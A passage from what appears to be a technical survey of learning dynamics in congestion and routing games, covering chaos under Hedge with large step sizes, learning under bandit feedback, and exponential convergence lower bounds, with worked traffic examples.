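### Cycles that double in length

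On unequal roads, the two-day cycle also becomes unstable as demand grows, and a four-day cycle replaces it. Further doublings follow, which mathematicians call the period-doubling route to chaos. The table shows where traffic on the running example's roads ends up if half the drivers start on A.

| a | Drivers, with step size 0.01 | Long-run share on A | Average cost relative to the lowest possible |
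|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 0.667 every day | 1.00 |
| 12 | 400 | 0.385, 0.948, repeating | 1.36 |
| 13 | about 433 | 0.301, 0.980, 0.458, 0.927, repeating | 1.39 |
| 20 | about 667 | 0.938, 0.062, almost 1, repeating | 1.82 |

The change from two days to four comes at about a = 12.6. With a = 15, or 500 drivers, the first twelve days show no obvious pattern:

0.500, 0.924, 0.204, 0.996, 0.654, 0.696, 0.596, 0.810, 0.331, 0.987, 0.383, 0.978

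Yet these twelve numbers average 0.67, close to the equilibrium share of 2/3. *The route to chaos in routing games* states that average play converges to equilibrium for every a if both roads are in use at the start.

The proof uses the quantity ln((1 − x)/x), which rises by a(x − b) each day under the map. Over T days it therefore changes by a times the sum of the daily deviations of x from b. It could grow without limit only if one of the roads kept getting emptier, but a nearly empty road is fast and attracts traffic again. The sum of the deviations therefore stays bounded, so dividing it by T gives an average deviation that goes to zero as T grows.

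### What the chaos theorem proves

The same calculation helps to prove chaos. If a = 20 and 10 per cent of drivers start on B, whose equilibrium share is 1/3, then 92 per cent are on B the next day, almost none the day after, and 6.7 per cent on the fourth day. The first three shares add up to slightly more than 1, three times the equilibrium share, so the fourth must be lower than the first.

Traffic on B thus rose after one day but was below its starting level after three. A theorem about continuous maps of an interval implies that such a map has a three-day cycle. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a three-day cycle implies cycles of every length and what is now called Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there is an uncountable "scrambled" set of starting points. Any two paths that start in this set repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart.

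It appears on every pair of unequal roads once a is large enough. The argument fails for identical roads because the three shares would have to add up to more than 1.5, and a share below one half, followed by one near 1 and one near 0, does not reach that total. *The route to chaos in routing games* also extends the instability results to more than two roads, polynomial costs and atomic games with many players.

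The theorem proves that some starts lead to irregular traffic, but not that most do. At a = 20 the scrambled set exists, but an even split and a start with 10 per cent on B both lead to the regular three-day cycle in the table.

### Regret and the cost of cycling

These cycles don't contradict the no-regret theorems, which guarantee that traffic in a nonatomic game is near equilibrium on most days, because Hedge with a fixed step size is not a no-regret rule. Average play converges to b, so the two roads have the same average cost in the long run, and a driver who always took the same road would face the equilibrium cost on average. Drivers who follow the cycle have a higher average cost, because more of them are on each road on its slow days.

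With 400 drivers, the equilibrium cost is about 267 and the average cost over the two-day cycle is about 362. Each driver therefore has an average regret of about 95 a day, however long the cycle lasts. This is consistent with the regret bound for Hedge, which has a term that never vanishes when the step size is fixed. For these drivers that term is 800, the highest possible cost, so the bound guarantees nothing.

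On roads whose costs are proportional to load, the equilibrium is also the split with the lowest total cost, so the price of anarchy is 1. The average cost of play, divided by this minimum, is

1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b))

For the identical roads with a = 12, the variance is about 0.184 and the ratio is 1.74. As a grows, each day nearly everyone ends up on the same road, and the ratio approaches 2, the worst possible for any traffic pattern on these roads.

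Steeper costs make the loss much larger. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies two identical roads whose cost is the load raised to the power p. When the step size is too large, traffic again alternates between two states, and as the step size grows the average cost approaches 2^p times the minimum, or 16 times when p = 4. The equilibrium is still the even split, which is optimal. Even on the worst network with costs of degree p, the price of anarchy grows only about as fast as p/ln p.

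### Smaller steps and larger crowds

The step size can instead shrink over time, for example to 1/√n on day n, but *The route to chaos in routing games* argues that this remedy may take far too long to work. With 3,000 drivers on the running example's roads, a is about 9,000/√n, so the equilibrium repels traffic until a falls below the threshold of 9, which takes a million days, or about 2,700 years.

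If demand grows in proportion to √n, doubling whenever the number of days n quadruples, it offsets the shrinking steps. Traffic can then stay in the chaotic range forever.

Theorists usually scale costs so that the highest possible cost is 1, which makes the regret look small. On this scale, one unit is the delay each driver would face if a whole city took the same road. The paper suggests that in New York, making up for a regret of that size could take hundreds of years of driving.

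The argument about waiting is stronger than the one about growth, since demand on a road network never grows without limit. Drivers could avoid the wait by starting with much smaller steps, but Piliouras and colleagues object that drivers would need to know the total demand and the shape of the cost functions to choose the right size. If costs rise with the fourth power of load, doubling demand requires steps sixteen times smaller, so drivers would have to respond less to each minute of delay just as delays were getting worse. Rules that adjust their own step size may not help either. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves that chaos can survive such adjustment in large populations, even with two options.

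### Drivers who forget, differ or skip days

Whether real traffic could cross the threshold depends on how sharply drivers respond. If moving all the traffic from B to A would change the difference in travel time by 60 minutes, then a = 9 corresponds to a step size of 0.15 per minute on the roads in the running example. At that step size, if A was ten minutes quicker than B one day, every driver's odds of taking A would be about 4.5 times as high the next day.

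Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* that experimental studies often find strong responses, with estimated intensities of choice sometimes in double digits. These estimates depend on each experiment's payoff units, so they do not directly show that commuters would exceed the threshold.

The same studies find that people discount old outcomes, but Hedge does not. Bielawski and colleagues therefore add a memory-loss parameter σ between 0 and 1. Before applying the latest costs, drivers raise their old odds to the power 1 − σ. Setting σ = 0 gives Hedge, and setting σ = 1 gives a logit response to yesterday's costs alone.

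Even with forgetting, traffic becomes unstable for every σ if a is large enough, but forgetting can replace chaos with a two-day cycle. For large a, this happens when b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). If b = 2/3, for example, σ must be above 1/2.

The assumption that all drivers are identical matters less here than it did with two players. *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) lets drivers differ in both their starting probabilities and their step sizes. Everyone sees the same costs, so a single running total of past imbalances determines how far each driver's odds have moved. The dynamics therefore reduce to a map of one variable, even with infinitely many different drivers.

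If every driver's own value of a is below 8, traffic converges to an equilibrium, and the starting probabilities determine which one. If b is not 1/2 and all the values of a are large enough, traffic becomes chaotic again. Even then, the average costs of the two roads are equal in the long run.

Diversity can still raise the threshold. In this model, small errors die out if the average of a · p(1 − p) over all drivers is below 2, where p is a driver's probability of taking A at equilibrium. Drivers with strong habits have a p near 0 or 1 and add little to this average. For example, suppose two thirds of drivers take A with probability 0.9 and the rest take it with probability 0.2. The equilibrium share is again 2/3, but if all drivers have the same a, the threshold is about 17.6 instead of 9.

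All these drivers still update at the same time every day. If a random half ignored each day's costs, the demand threshold for identical drivers would double to 18, because only half as much traffic would respond to any imbalance. Commuters who rarely reconsider their route are therefore much less likely to produce these cycles than the basic model suggests, though large enough demand would still exceed the threshold.

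### Other rules and persistent noise

Other rules besides Hedge have these problems. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) study a family of rules in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*. Under these rules, drivers choose the probabilities that minimise the sum of a penalty and the total past cost multiplied by a step size. The penalty keeps every probability above zero, and one choice of penalty gives Hedge.

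Each rule in the family replaces ln((1 − x)/x) with some decreasing function Ψ(x), whose value rises by a(x − b) each day, so average play converges to equilibrium by the same argument as before. The equilibrium attracts nearby traffic if a is below −2Ψ′(b). With the penalty −ln x − ln(1 − x), this threshold is 22.5 on the running example's roads, compared with 9 for Hedge. Chaos still occurs on unequal roads when a is large enough.

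Under Hedge, an equilibrium that attracts nearby starting points also attracts every other start in which both roads are used. This does not hold for every rule in the family. Bielawski and colleagues construct one for which, at b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, the equilibrium is locally stable but chaos exists elsewhere in the same game, so a test that examines only small disturbances would miss the chaos.

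Piliouras and colleagues show that projected gradient descent, which is outside this family, can also be chaotic. This rule moves probabilities in a straight line and stops them at 0 or 1. In their simulated example, the traffic never reaches either limit, so the chaos comes from overshooting alone. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare exponential weights with imitation and a biological model of selection. All three approach the continuous-time replicator equation as steps shrink, but with larger steps they can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two options.

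Random disturbances prevent exact convergence even when the step size is small. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) study rules from the same general family with a fixed step size and noise that never fades. Their games have finitely many players who choose from a continuous range of actions. An example is two haulage firms that each split a fleet between roads A and B.

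Their main positive result requires strong monotonicity, a stricter version of the condition in Smith's theorem, which the haulage example meets. Under this condition, play keeps returning to the neighbourhood of equilibrium, although it may leave infinitely often. If the equilibrium is not at the edge of the range of actions, the long-run distribution of play is unique. The result also gives a radius around the equilibrium that grows with the noise and with the square root of the step size. In the long run, play spends at least three quarters of its time within twice that radius, provided this region does not reach the edge.

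Smaller steps thus keep play closer to equilibrium, but they lengthen the bound on the time it takes to get there. The radius stays positive even without noise, so the theorem is compatible with cycles caused by large steps. Without strong monotonicity, play can fail to concentrate near equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues prove that in some zero-sum games, noise makes play drift away from equilibrium on average.

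## Proofs for players who see only their own costs

The convergence proofs for Hedge assume that players learn after every round what each option would have cost. A commuter without traffic reports learns only how long their own trip took, so one bad first trip on another road could lead them to avoid it forever. If one of the six drivers first tries road B when the other five are also on it, that driver has a cost of 12 and, if they never return to B, will not notice if it empties.

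Trying such a road again loses the commuter time and makes everyone else's delays more erratic. The commuter also needs a way to compare the roads while seeing the delay on only one each day.

### Importance weighting

The usual method is importance weighting. The player divides each observed cost by the probability of observing it, and estimates zero for anything not observed that day.

Suppose three of the other five drivers always take A and two always take B. The sixth driver takes A with probability 0.9, at a cost of 4, and B with probability 0.1, at a cost of 6. The estimate for B is 6/0.1 = 60 on days when this driver takes B and 0 on other days, so it averages 6, the correct cost. The estimate for A is 4/0.9, or about 4.44, on days when the driver takes A and 0 on other days, so it averages 4. The driver does not need to know what the others did, as long as the random choice of road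 does not depend on that day's costs.

The estimates are right on average but vary widely. For a cost c observed with probability p, the estimate's variance is c²(1/p − 1). The estimate for B has a standard deviation of 18, three times the cost. If the driver took B only one day in a hundred, the standard deviation would be about 60.

Such jumps disturb a rule like Hedge. With a step size of 0.1, a single estimate of 60 cuts the probability of taking B from 10 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The player must then take A for about 15 days, at a cost of 4 each day, before the probability returns to 10 per cent.

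Giving every option a minimum probability limits the jumps in the estimates. If the driver takes each road with probability at least μ, no estimate can exceed the highest possible cost divided by μ. But this also keeps play away from a pure equilibrium. A driver who should always take A, but takes B one day in twenty at an extra cost of 2, adds an average of 0.1 to her daily cost. To reach such an equilibrium exactly, players have to reduce their exploration towards zero, but slowly enough that their estimates remain usable.

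### Perceived costs and smoothed choice

Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, avoid importance weighting. In their model, drivers update perceived costs and choose routes by the logit formula, as in the day-to-day traffic models, but each trip changes only the perceived cost of the route taken. The weight on new observations shrinks over time, for example as 1/t on day t.

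If this process settles, each driver's perceived costs equal the expected costs given how everyone chooses. Cominetti and colleagues show that these rest points are Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which players also get a bonus for spreading their choices. The rest points are therefore only approximate equilibria of the original game.

For parallel routes, the process converges with probability one if drivers react weakly enough to cost differences. If all N drivers have the same reaction strength θ, and one extra car adds at most δ to the cost of any route, the condition is θ(N − 1)δ < 2. For the six drivers, δ is 2, so θ must be below 0.2. With θ just below 0.2, each driver ends up taking A with probability 0.60, compared with 0.73 at the mixed equilibrium, and could save about 0.8 a day by always taking A. With 600 drivers on the same roads, θ would have to be below 0.0017.

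This condition is probably stricter than necessary. Cominetti and colleagues found in simulations that identical drivers converged whenever θδ < 2, regardless of their number, but could prove this only for starts near the rest point. Under this weaker condition, the limit for the six drivers would be θ = 1, where the possible saving is about 0.24. When drivers react even more strongly, several rest points can exist, with different drivers favouring different roads.

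*An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) notes that the original condition is hard to meet with many players, and obtains a similar result for traffic under a much weaker condition. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, designed another rule that uses only a player's own payoffs. In potential games it comes as close to a Nash equilibrium as desired, even if players observe their payoffs with errors and do not update at the same time.

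### Hedge with fading exploration

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2017) return to Hedge in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* to reach an exact equilibrium. Each player follows Hedge using estimated payoffs, except that with a small probability the player picks an option uniformly at random. Their theorem covers generic potential games, in which small changes to the payoffs neither create nor remove equilibria.

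If the exploration probability stays constant, daily play converges to an approximate equilibrium. If it decreases at a suitable rate, daily play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability one. The proof compares play with the replicator equation, as Krichene and colleagues do for large populations. Here, however, the variance of the estimates can grow without limit as the exploration probability falls, so Cohen and colleagues had to extend Benaïm's theory.

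They also show that the final approach to a pure equilibrium is almost exponentially fast if exploration stays constant. This does not limit the total waiting time, because the theorem does not say how long play may take to get near the equilibrium. (Their paper uses "semi-bandit" for noisy information about every option, which is closer to what is called full feedback here.)

### Estimating roads instead of routes

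On a larger network, a player can have too many routes to try each one. Twenty pairs of parallel roads joined end to end contain only 40 roads but more than a million routes. A commuter who tried a new route every day would need almost 2,900 years to try them all.

Drivers who observe the delay on each road they use can learn from one trip about every route that shares a road with the one they took. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) use this information in *Taming the Exponential Action Set*, with a version of Hedge that keeps one weight per road. The probability of choosing a route is proportional to the product of its roads' weights.

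Estimating the cost of each road rather than each route reduces the term in the regret proof that measures how widely the estimates vary. On the chain of twenty pairs, with costs of at most 1 per road, this term can be about 420 million if a driver starts by choosing uniformly and estimates each route separately. It is at most 820 if the driver estimates each road. Dong and colleagues prove that regret after T rounds is at most of order kF√T, where k is the number of roads on a route and F the number in the network.

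Dong and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that players have full feedback and start near a strict equilibrium, and that every set of k resources is an allowed choice. The chain of roads violates the last condition because no player can take both roads of a pair. Dong and colleagues leave open whether play converges under partial feedback.

Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, had already proved a convergence bound that does not depend on the number of routes. Their players estimate costs and repeatedly shift a little probability towards the option that looks best, a technique called the Frank–Wolfe method, while continuing to explore. With n players and m resources, the average deviation gain falls below ε after a number of rounds of order

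- n¹²m⁹/ε⁶ if players see the cost of each resource they use
- n¹²m¹²/ε⁶ if they see only their total cost.

Cui and colleagues also studied a central service, such as a navigation app, that collects everyone's observations and assigns the routes. When the observations include the cost of each resource, the service needs only about nm²/ε² rounds. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of rounds by a hundred with the central service and by a million without it.

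### Gradient steps on road probabilities

The rule by Cui and colleagues has no guarantee for a player whose opponents don't follow it. They asked whether one rule could both lead everyone to equilibrium and guarantee vanishing regret against any opponents. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) gives such a rule for players who see the cost of each resource they use.

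A player keeps a probability for each road, and together these must match some distribution over valid routes. Each day the player finds such a distribution over at most m + 1 routes and draws one route from it. After the trip, the player estimates the road costs by importance weighting, multiplies the estimates by the step size, subtracts the results from the probabilities, and moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

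For example, suppose a driver takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and one day takes B at a cost of 4. The estimated cost of B is 4/0.4 = 10. With a step size of 0.02, the probability of B falls by 0.2, leaving 0.6 and 0.2. These sum to 0.8, so the rule adds 0.1 to each to reach the nearest valid pair, 0.7 and 0.3. The rule also keeps the probability of each useful road above a minimum that shrinks as t^(−1/5).

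The proof again uses Rosenthal's potential. Its slope with respect to a player's probability of using a road equals the player's expected cost on that road. When each player takes these steps separately, the players together move down the potential, apart from random errors in the estimates. The potential is not convex, so they may not reach its lowest point. But any point where no player can lower the potential alone is an equilibrium, pure or mixed.

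Panageas and colleagues prove that the average deviation gain falls below ε after on the order of n^6.5 · m^7/ε^5 rounds if players know n and m. If they do not, the bound is n^7.5 · m^12.5/ε^5. The guarantee covers most rounds, but the last round could be an exception.

For the six drivers and ε = 0.1, the smaller bound is more than a trillion days, even without its constant factors. Actual play may converge much faster. Panageas and colleagues simulated two players on a chain of paired links with hundreds of thousands of routes. The deviation gain fell roughly as t^(−1/2), compared with t^(−1/5) in the theorem, and was also small in the last round.

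Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, extended the approach to players who see only their total cost. A driver who knows only the length of the whole trip cannot tell which road caused a delay, but can compare trips. If the network has two pairs of roads, A1 or B1 followed by A2 or B2, then on any given day

cost(B1, B2) = cost(A1, B2) + cost(B1, A2) − cost(A1, A2)

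The costs of three routes are therefore enough to work out all four. For the chain of twenty pairs, 21 routes are enough to work out more than a million. Dadi and colleagues have players explore by choosing routes at random from such a set. They use a barycentric spanner, a set chosen so that the formulas never multiply a cost by a large number, which would magnify errors in the estimates.

The number of rounds again grows as 1/ε^5 and is polynomial in n and m, though with higher powers than when players see each road's cost. In networks without directed cycles, players can also do each round's calculations in polynomial time.

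### A penalty for disagreement

These bounds on the average deviation gain do not cover play on each day. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, prove a rate of convergence to the symmetric mixed equilibrium that holds on every day, from any starting point. In this equilibrium, all players have the same probability of using any given resource. Each of the six drivers, for example, takes A with probability 11/15. The result covers games in which all players have the same options and costs strictly increase with load.

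If players always had identical probabilities, reaching this equilibrium would be fairly easy. When everyone becomes more likely to use a road, its expected cost rises, so the potential is strictly convex across these symmetric states and has one minimum. But players who draw their routes independently have different experiences, so their probabilities drift apart, and the potential curves downward as they separate. For the six drivers, it falls by 3δ² when one driver's probability of taking A rises by δ and another's falls by δ, so ordinary gradient steps would increase the difference.

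Michou and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the potential:

(ρ/2) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here xᵢ lists player i's probabilities of using each resource, x̄ is the average of xᵢ over all players, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty adds 2ρδ². With ρ = 3, disagreement raises the total by 6δ² − 3δ² = 3δ², so gradient steps now reduce the disagreement.

The penalty is zero whenever players agree, so it does not move the symmetric equilibrium. Michou and colleagues prove that if ρ is large enough, the sum of the potential and the penalty is strongly convex over all states, and the symmetric equilibrium is its only minimum. When costs rise linearly, ρ must exceed the steepest slope, which is 2 for these roads.

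For each player, the penalty works like a toll. A driver who takes A more often than average adds ρ times the difference to the estimated cost of A. With ρ = 3, a driver who takes A with probability 0.9 when the average is 0.7 adds 0.6 to the estimated cost of A and subtracts 0.6 from that of B.

A driver cannot see the other drivers' probabilities but can estimate their sum from the loads, so the drivers don't need to communicate. Suppose a driver takes A half the time and the other five each take it with probability 0.8. On days when the driver takes A, an average of four others do too. Dividing the number seen by the driver's own probability of taking A, 1/2, gives an average estimate of eight. On days when the driver takes B, the estimate is zero. The average over all days is four, which is the sum of the other drivers' probabilities.

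Each player updates underlying probabilities by gradient steps proportional to 1/t, and mixes in exploration when choosing a route. More exploration makes the estimates less noisy but takes play further from the underlying probabilities. If exploration shrinks as t^(−b), the noise contributes an error of order t^(−(2−b)) to each update, and the deviation from the underlying probabilities contributes one of order t^(−(1+2b)). The two errors are of the same order when b = 1/3.

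With this choice, the expected deviation gain on day t is at most of order t^(−1/3), and the players' probabilities converge to the symmetric equilibrium with probability one. The bound's constant is polynomial in the numbers of players and resources. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many days, compared with 32 times for the average gain in Panageas and colleagues' theorem.

The rate cannot be better with this amount of exploration. Michou and colleagues give an example with two players and two roads, one of which always costs at least 2 more than the other. At equilibrium nobody uses the more expensive road, but players who explore evenly take it with probability at least half the exploration weight. The possible saving is therefore at least the full exploration weight, which shrinks as t^(−1/3).

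In the running example, the faster convergence leads to an equilibrium that is worse for the six drivers. Their expected total cost there is 28, compared with 24 at a pure equilibrium. The penalty prevents them from specialising, which is how they reach a pure equilibrium under the replicator equation.

### The guarantees compared

In this table, "most days" means that the theorem bounds the deviation gain averaged over rounds, and "daily" means that the players' choice probabilities converge. None of these results is about the deviation gain of average play.

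| Source | Feedback | Rounds or rate | Which play | Target | What players must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cominetti and colleagues | Own total cost | No rate | Daily | Smoothed mixed equilibrium | Own routes |
| Cohen and colleagues | Own total cost | No bound on total time | Daily | Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed | Own options |
| Cui and colleagues | Each resource used, or own total cost | Order 1/ε⁶ | Most days | Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed | Own options and the resources in each |
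| Panageas and colleagues | Each resource used | Order 1/ε⁵ | Most days | Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed | Own options; n and m for the better bound |
| Dadi and colleagues | Own total cost | Order 1/ε⁵ | Most days | Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed | Own options, n, m and the highest cost |
| Dong and colleagues | Full, for convergence | Almost exponential, from a nearby start | Daily | Strict pure equilibrium | Own options |
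| Michou and colleagues | Cost and load of each resource used | Gain of order t^(−1/3) | Daily | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Shared options, n, and how steeply costs rise |

Commuters would find it hard to get the information that Michou and colleagues require. A driver can tell that a road is busy, but would have to count the cars on it and know how many other people are choosing a route that morning. The requirement is more realistic for devices sharing a communication network, if the network reports its loads.

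### Would selfish players use these rules?

All the convergence theorems assume that every player follows the same kind of rule. A selfish player would want to know how the rule performs when the others behave differently, and regret against arbitrary opponents measures this.

The rules by Panageas and colleagues and by Dadi and colleagues have regret of order T^(4/5) against any opponents, so regret per round vanishes, but it can do so slowly. After a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 0.06 per round, compared with 0.001 for the √T regret of Dong and colleagues' rule. A player who cared only about this guarantee would prefer the √T rule, although nobody has shown that it leads to equilibrium under partial feedback.

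Panageas and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their own rule. Changing its step sizes and exploration reduces its regret to order T^(3/4), but slows the guaranteed rate of convergence from T^(−1/5) to T^(−1/8). At the slower rate, cutting the bound on the average deviation gain tenfold would take a hundred million times as many rounds, instead of a hundred thousand times as many.

With the consensus penalty, expected regret is of order T^(2/3) if everyone uses the rule. Against other opponents, however, it can grow in proportion to T. In an example from Michou and colleagues, two players choose between identical roads, each with a cost equal to its load, and the second player always takes A. The first should always take B, at a cost of 1 instead of 2. But the penalty makes it costly to differ from the other player. If the first player takes A with probability p, the penalised cost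 of A minus that of B is

1 − ρ(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 1 − 1/ρ, and play converges there. With ρ = 3, the first player joins the other on A two days out of three and has a regret of 2/3 per day, however long the game lasts. Both players average a cost of 5/3, when each would have a cost of 1 if they used different roads.

A weaker penalty reduces this loss. In this game ρ only has to exceed 1, and with ρ = 1.1 the regret is about 0.09 per day. But the combined potential then curves only slightly in the directions where players disagree, and the convergence bound becomes much larger.

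Michou and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which each player tracks their estimated regret and permanently drops the penalty if that estimate exceeds a threshold of order t^(2/3) after t rounds. They do not prove that the combined rule works. The threshold would have to be high enough that players rarely cross it by chance, because the convergence theorem no longer applies once any player drops the penalty.

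## Proofs that convergence can take exponentially many rounds

If the six drivers switch roads one at a time, they reach equilibrium after at most four improving switches. In larger games, the same procedure still converges, but it can take too long to be of practical use. Computer scientists distinguish polynomial growth, where the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of the game, from exponential growth, where it can double with every few players or resources added. The bounds for players with partial feedback are polynomial, even though some are in the trillions of days.

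### Counting by switching routes

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) studies how hard it is to find a pure equilibrium of a congestion game. The problem belongs to the class PLS (polynomial local search), in which every candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbours, and there is a quick way to find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists. The task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. In a congestion game, the candidates are the states, the score is the potential, and neighbouring states differ in one player's choice. Although each step is quick, the search may take an enormous number of steps.

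Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, so a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every problem in PLS. In the simplest version of their proof, each player chooses one of two sides. Certain groups of three players share two resources, one for each side. A resource causes no delay with one or two users, but with three it delays each of them by a weight w that depends on the group. An equilibrium is then a division of the players that no single switch improves, and Schäffer and Yannakakis had already shown that finding such a division is PLS-complete.

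That result is evidence of difficulty, because nobody knows a fast method for all of PLS. Fabrikant and colleagues also prove, without assuming that PLS is hard, that some games have starting states from which every sequence of improving switches to an equilibrium is exponentially long. Choosing cleverly who moves next does not shorten the sequence enough to avoid this.

Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, construct a game that works like a binary counter, with a group of players for each digit. When a digit changes from 0 to 1, its players temporarily change the loads on resources that the lower digits use, so those digits return to 0 and start counting again. With twenty digits, the players pass through more than a million numbers before they stop.

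The counter relies on players who exchange one resource for two. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if every best response breaks down into one-for-one exchanges, the players need at most n²·m·r best responses to reach equilibrium, where n is the number of players, m the number of resources and r the most resources any player uses at once.

When each driver uses a single road, a short proof shows that at most n²·m improving switches can occur, where n is the number of drivers and m is the number of roads. Suppose we rank the n·m possible costs from lowest to highest and replace each cost with its rank. An improving switch gives the driver a lower-ranked cost, so a potential calculated from the ranks falls by at least 1. That potential starts no higher than n²·m, which is 72 for the six drivers.

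The theorem also covers the chain of twenty pairs of parallel roads, where six drivers need at most 28,800 best responses. Most road networks lack this structure, because the alternative to a direct road is often two shorter ones.

Another favourable case is a network where all drivers have the same origin and destination. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each link with n parallel links that hold one driver each. The weights of these links are the amounts that the first, second, third and later drivers would add to the potential. The routing of n drivers with the lowest total weight minimises the potential, and standard algorithms find it quickly. But Ackermann and colleagues prove that when drivers switch routes by themselves, some networks with a shared origin and destination have starting points from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long.

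### Players who ignore small savings

Players might converge faster if they switched only for a substantial saving. *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Chien and Sinclair, 2007) studies players who switch only if doing so cuts their own cost by more than a fraction ε. Unlike the deviation gain, this threshold is relative to the player's current cost. With ε = 0.1, for example, a driver ignores a five-minute saving on an hour's journey.

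They assume that all players have the same options and that one more user multiplies a resource's cost by at most α. If the player with the largest percentage saving always moves next, play stops after at most about

(nα/ε) · ln(nC)

moves, where C is the highest possible cost and costs are whole numbers. For 1,000 drivers with α = 2, ε = 0.1 and C equal to a million, this is about 414,000 moves, or 414 per driver.

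The proof shows that every move lowers the potential by at least a fraction ε/(αn). The potential is at most the sum of all players' costs, so the highest cost is at least 1/n of the potential. The player with that cost could copy the mover's new choice at no more than α times the mover's new cost. Since the mover has the largest percentage saving, its old cost must be at least 1/α of the highest cost, and therefore at least 1/(αn) of the potential.

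A similar bound holds for any order of moves, as long as every player regularly gets a chance to move. Finding an exact equilibrium in these games is still PLS-complete, even with α = 2.

The copying argument fails when players have different options, as commuters with different homes and workplaces do. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008), Skopalik and Vöcking study such games when players move only if they can cut their cost by a given factor. They prove that some of these games have starting states from which every sequence of moves is exponentially long, even if each extra user raises costs by a limited factor. For general cost functions, finding a state where no player can make such a cut is PLS-complete, however large the chosen factor.

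Linear costs make approximation easier. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* presents a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a state where no player can cut its cost by a factor of much more than two. Exact pure equilibria remain hard to find, because finding one is PLS-complete in network games with linear costs, a result that *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) credits to Ackermann and colleagues.

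### Mixed equilibria

Finding an equilibrium is still hard when either a pure or a mixed one will do. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that this problem is complete for the class of problems that lie in both PLS and PPAD. Problems in PPAD have solutions because of an argument related to fixed points. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) extends the completeness result to network games with linear costs.

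These results also limit learning rules. A computer can simulate the players, so if a rule was quick to compute and always reached equilibrium in polynomially many rounds, simulating it would solve every problem in the class quickly.

The hardness applies when the permitted error, ε, is exponentially small. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, note that gradient descent finds approximate equilibria in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. Such a bound grows exponentially if ε has to halve with each added player, but not if ε is fixed at 0.01.

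### A staircase for players with long memories

Some popular learning rules are exponentially slow even when moderate accuracy is enough. The main example is a game that Panageas, Patris, Skoulakis and Cevher designed in 2023 to study fictitious play. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the payoff in the cell where they meet. This is the version with four options each:

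| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

From the cell with payoff 1, the only improving switch is to row 4, where the payoff is 2. From there, the only improving switch is to column 4, where the payoff is 3. The players keep alternating along a path that spirals inwards, and if they switch one at a time, they reach the cell with payoff 7 in six moves.

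In fictitious play, players instead respond to each other's whole history. Suppose both start at the cell with payoff 1 and break ties in favour of their current option.

| Payoff | Rounds spent there | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Row player |
| 2 | 2 | Column player |
| 3 | 7 | Row player |
| 4 | 28 | Column player |
| 5 | 141 | Row player |
| 6 | 846 | Column player |
| 7 | All later rounds | Nobody |

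At the payoff of 6, the column player would earn 7 by choosing column 3. But over the previous 179 rounds, column 3 would have earned nothing and column 2 would have earned 845. Column 3 gains only 1 per round on column 2, so the column player takes 846 rounds to switch. Those rounds then become part of the history that the next step must outweigh.

In this game the players reach equilibrium in round 1,026. With six options each, they need about 4.7 million rounds, and with eight they need about 110 billion.

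Throughout the 846 rounds, neither player's total regret exceeds 3. The column player could gain by switching to column 3 now, but that column has not been a better choice over the whole history. Players can therefore have vanishing regret and still take extremely long to reach equilibrium.

Fictitious play can also be slow when players have opposite interests. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for any whole number k ≥ 2, a zero-sum game in which the distance between average play and equilibrium shrinks only as t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. In their game for k = 7, each player has 59 options, and halving the distance to equilibrium takes about 128 times as many rounds.

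### Regret matching

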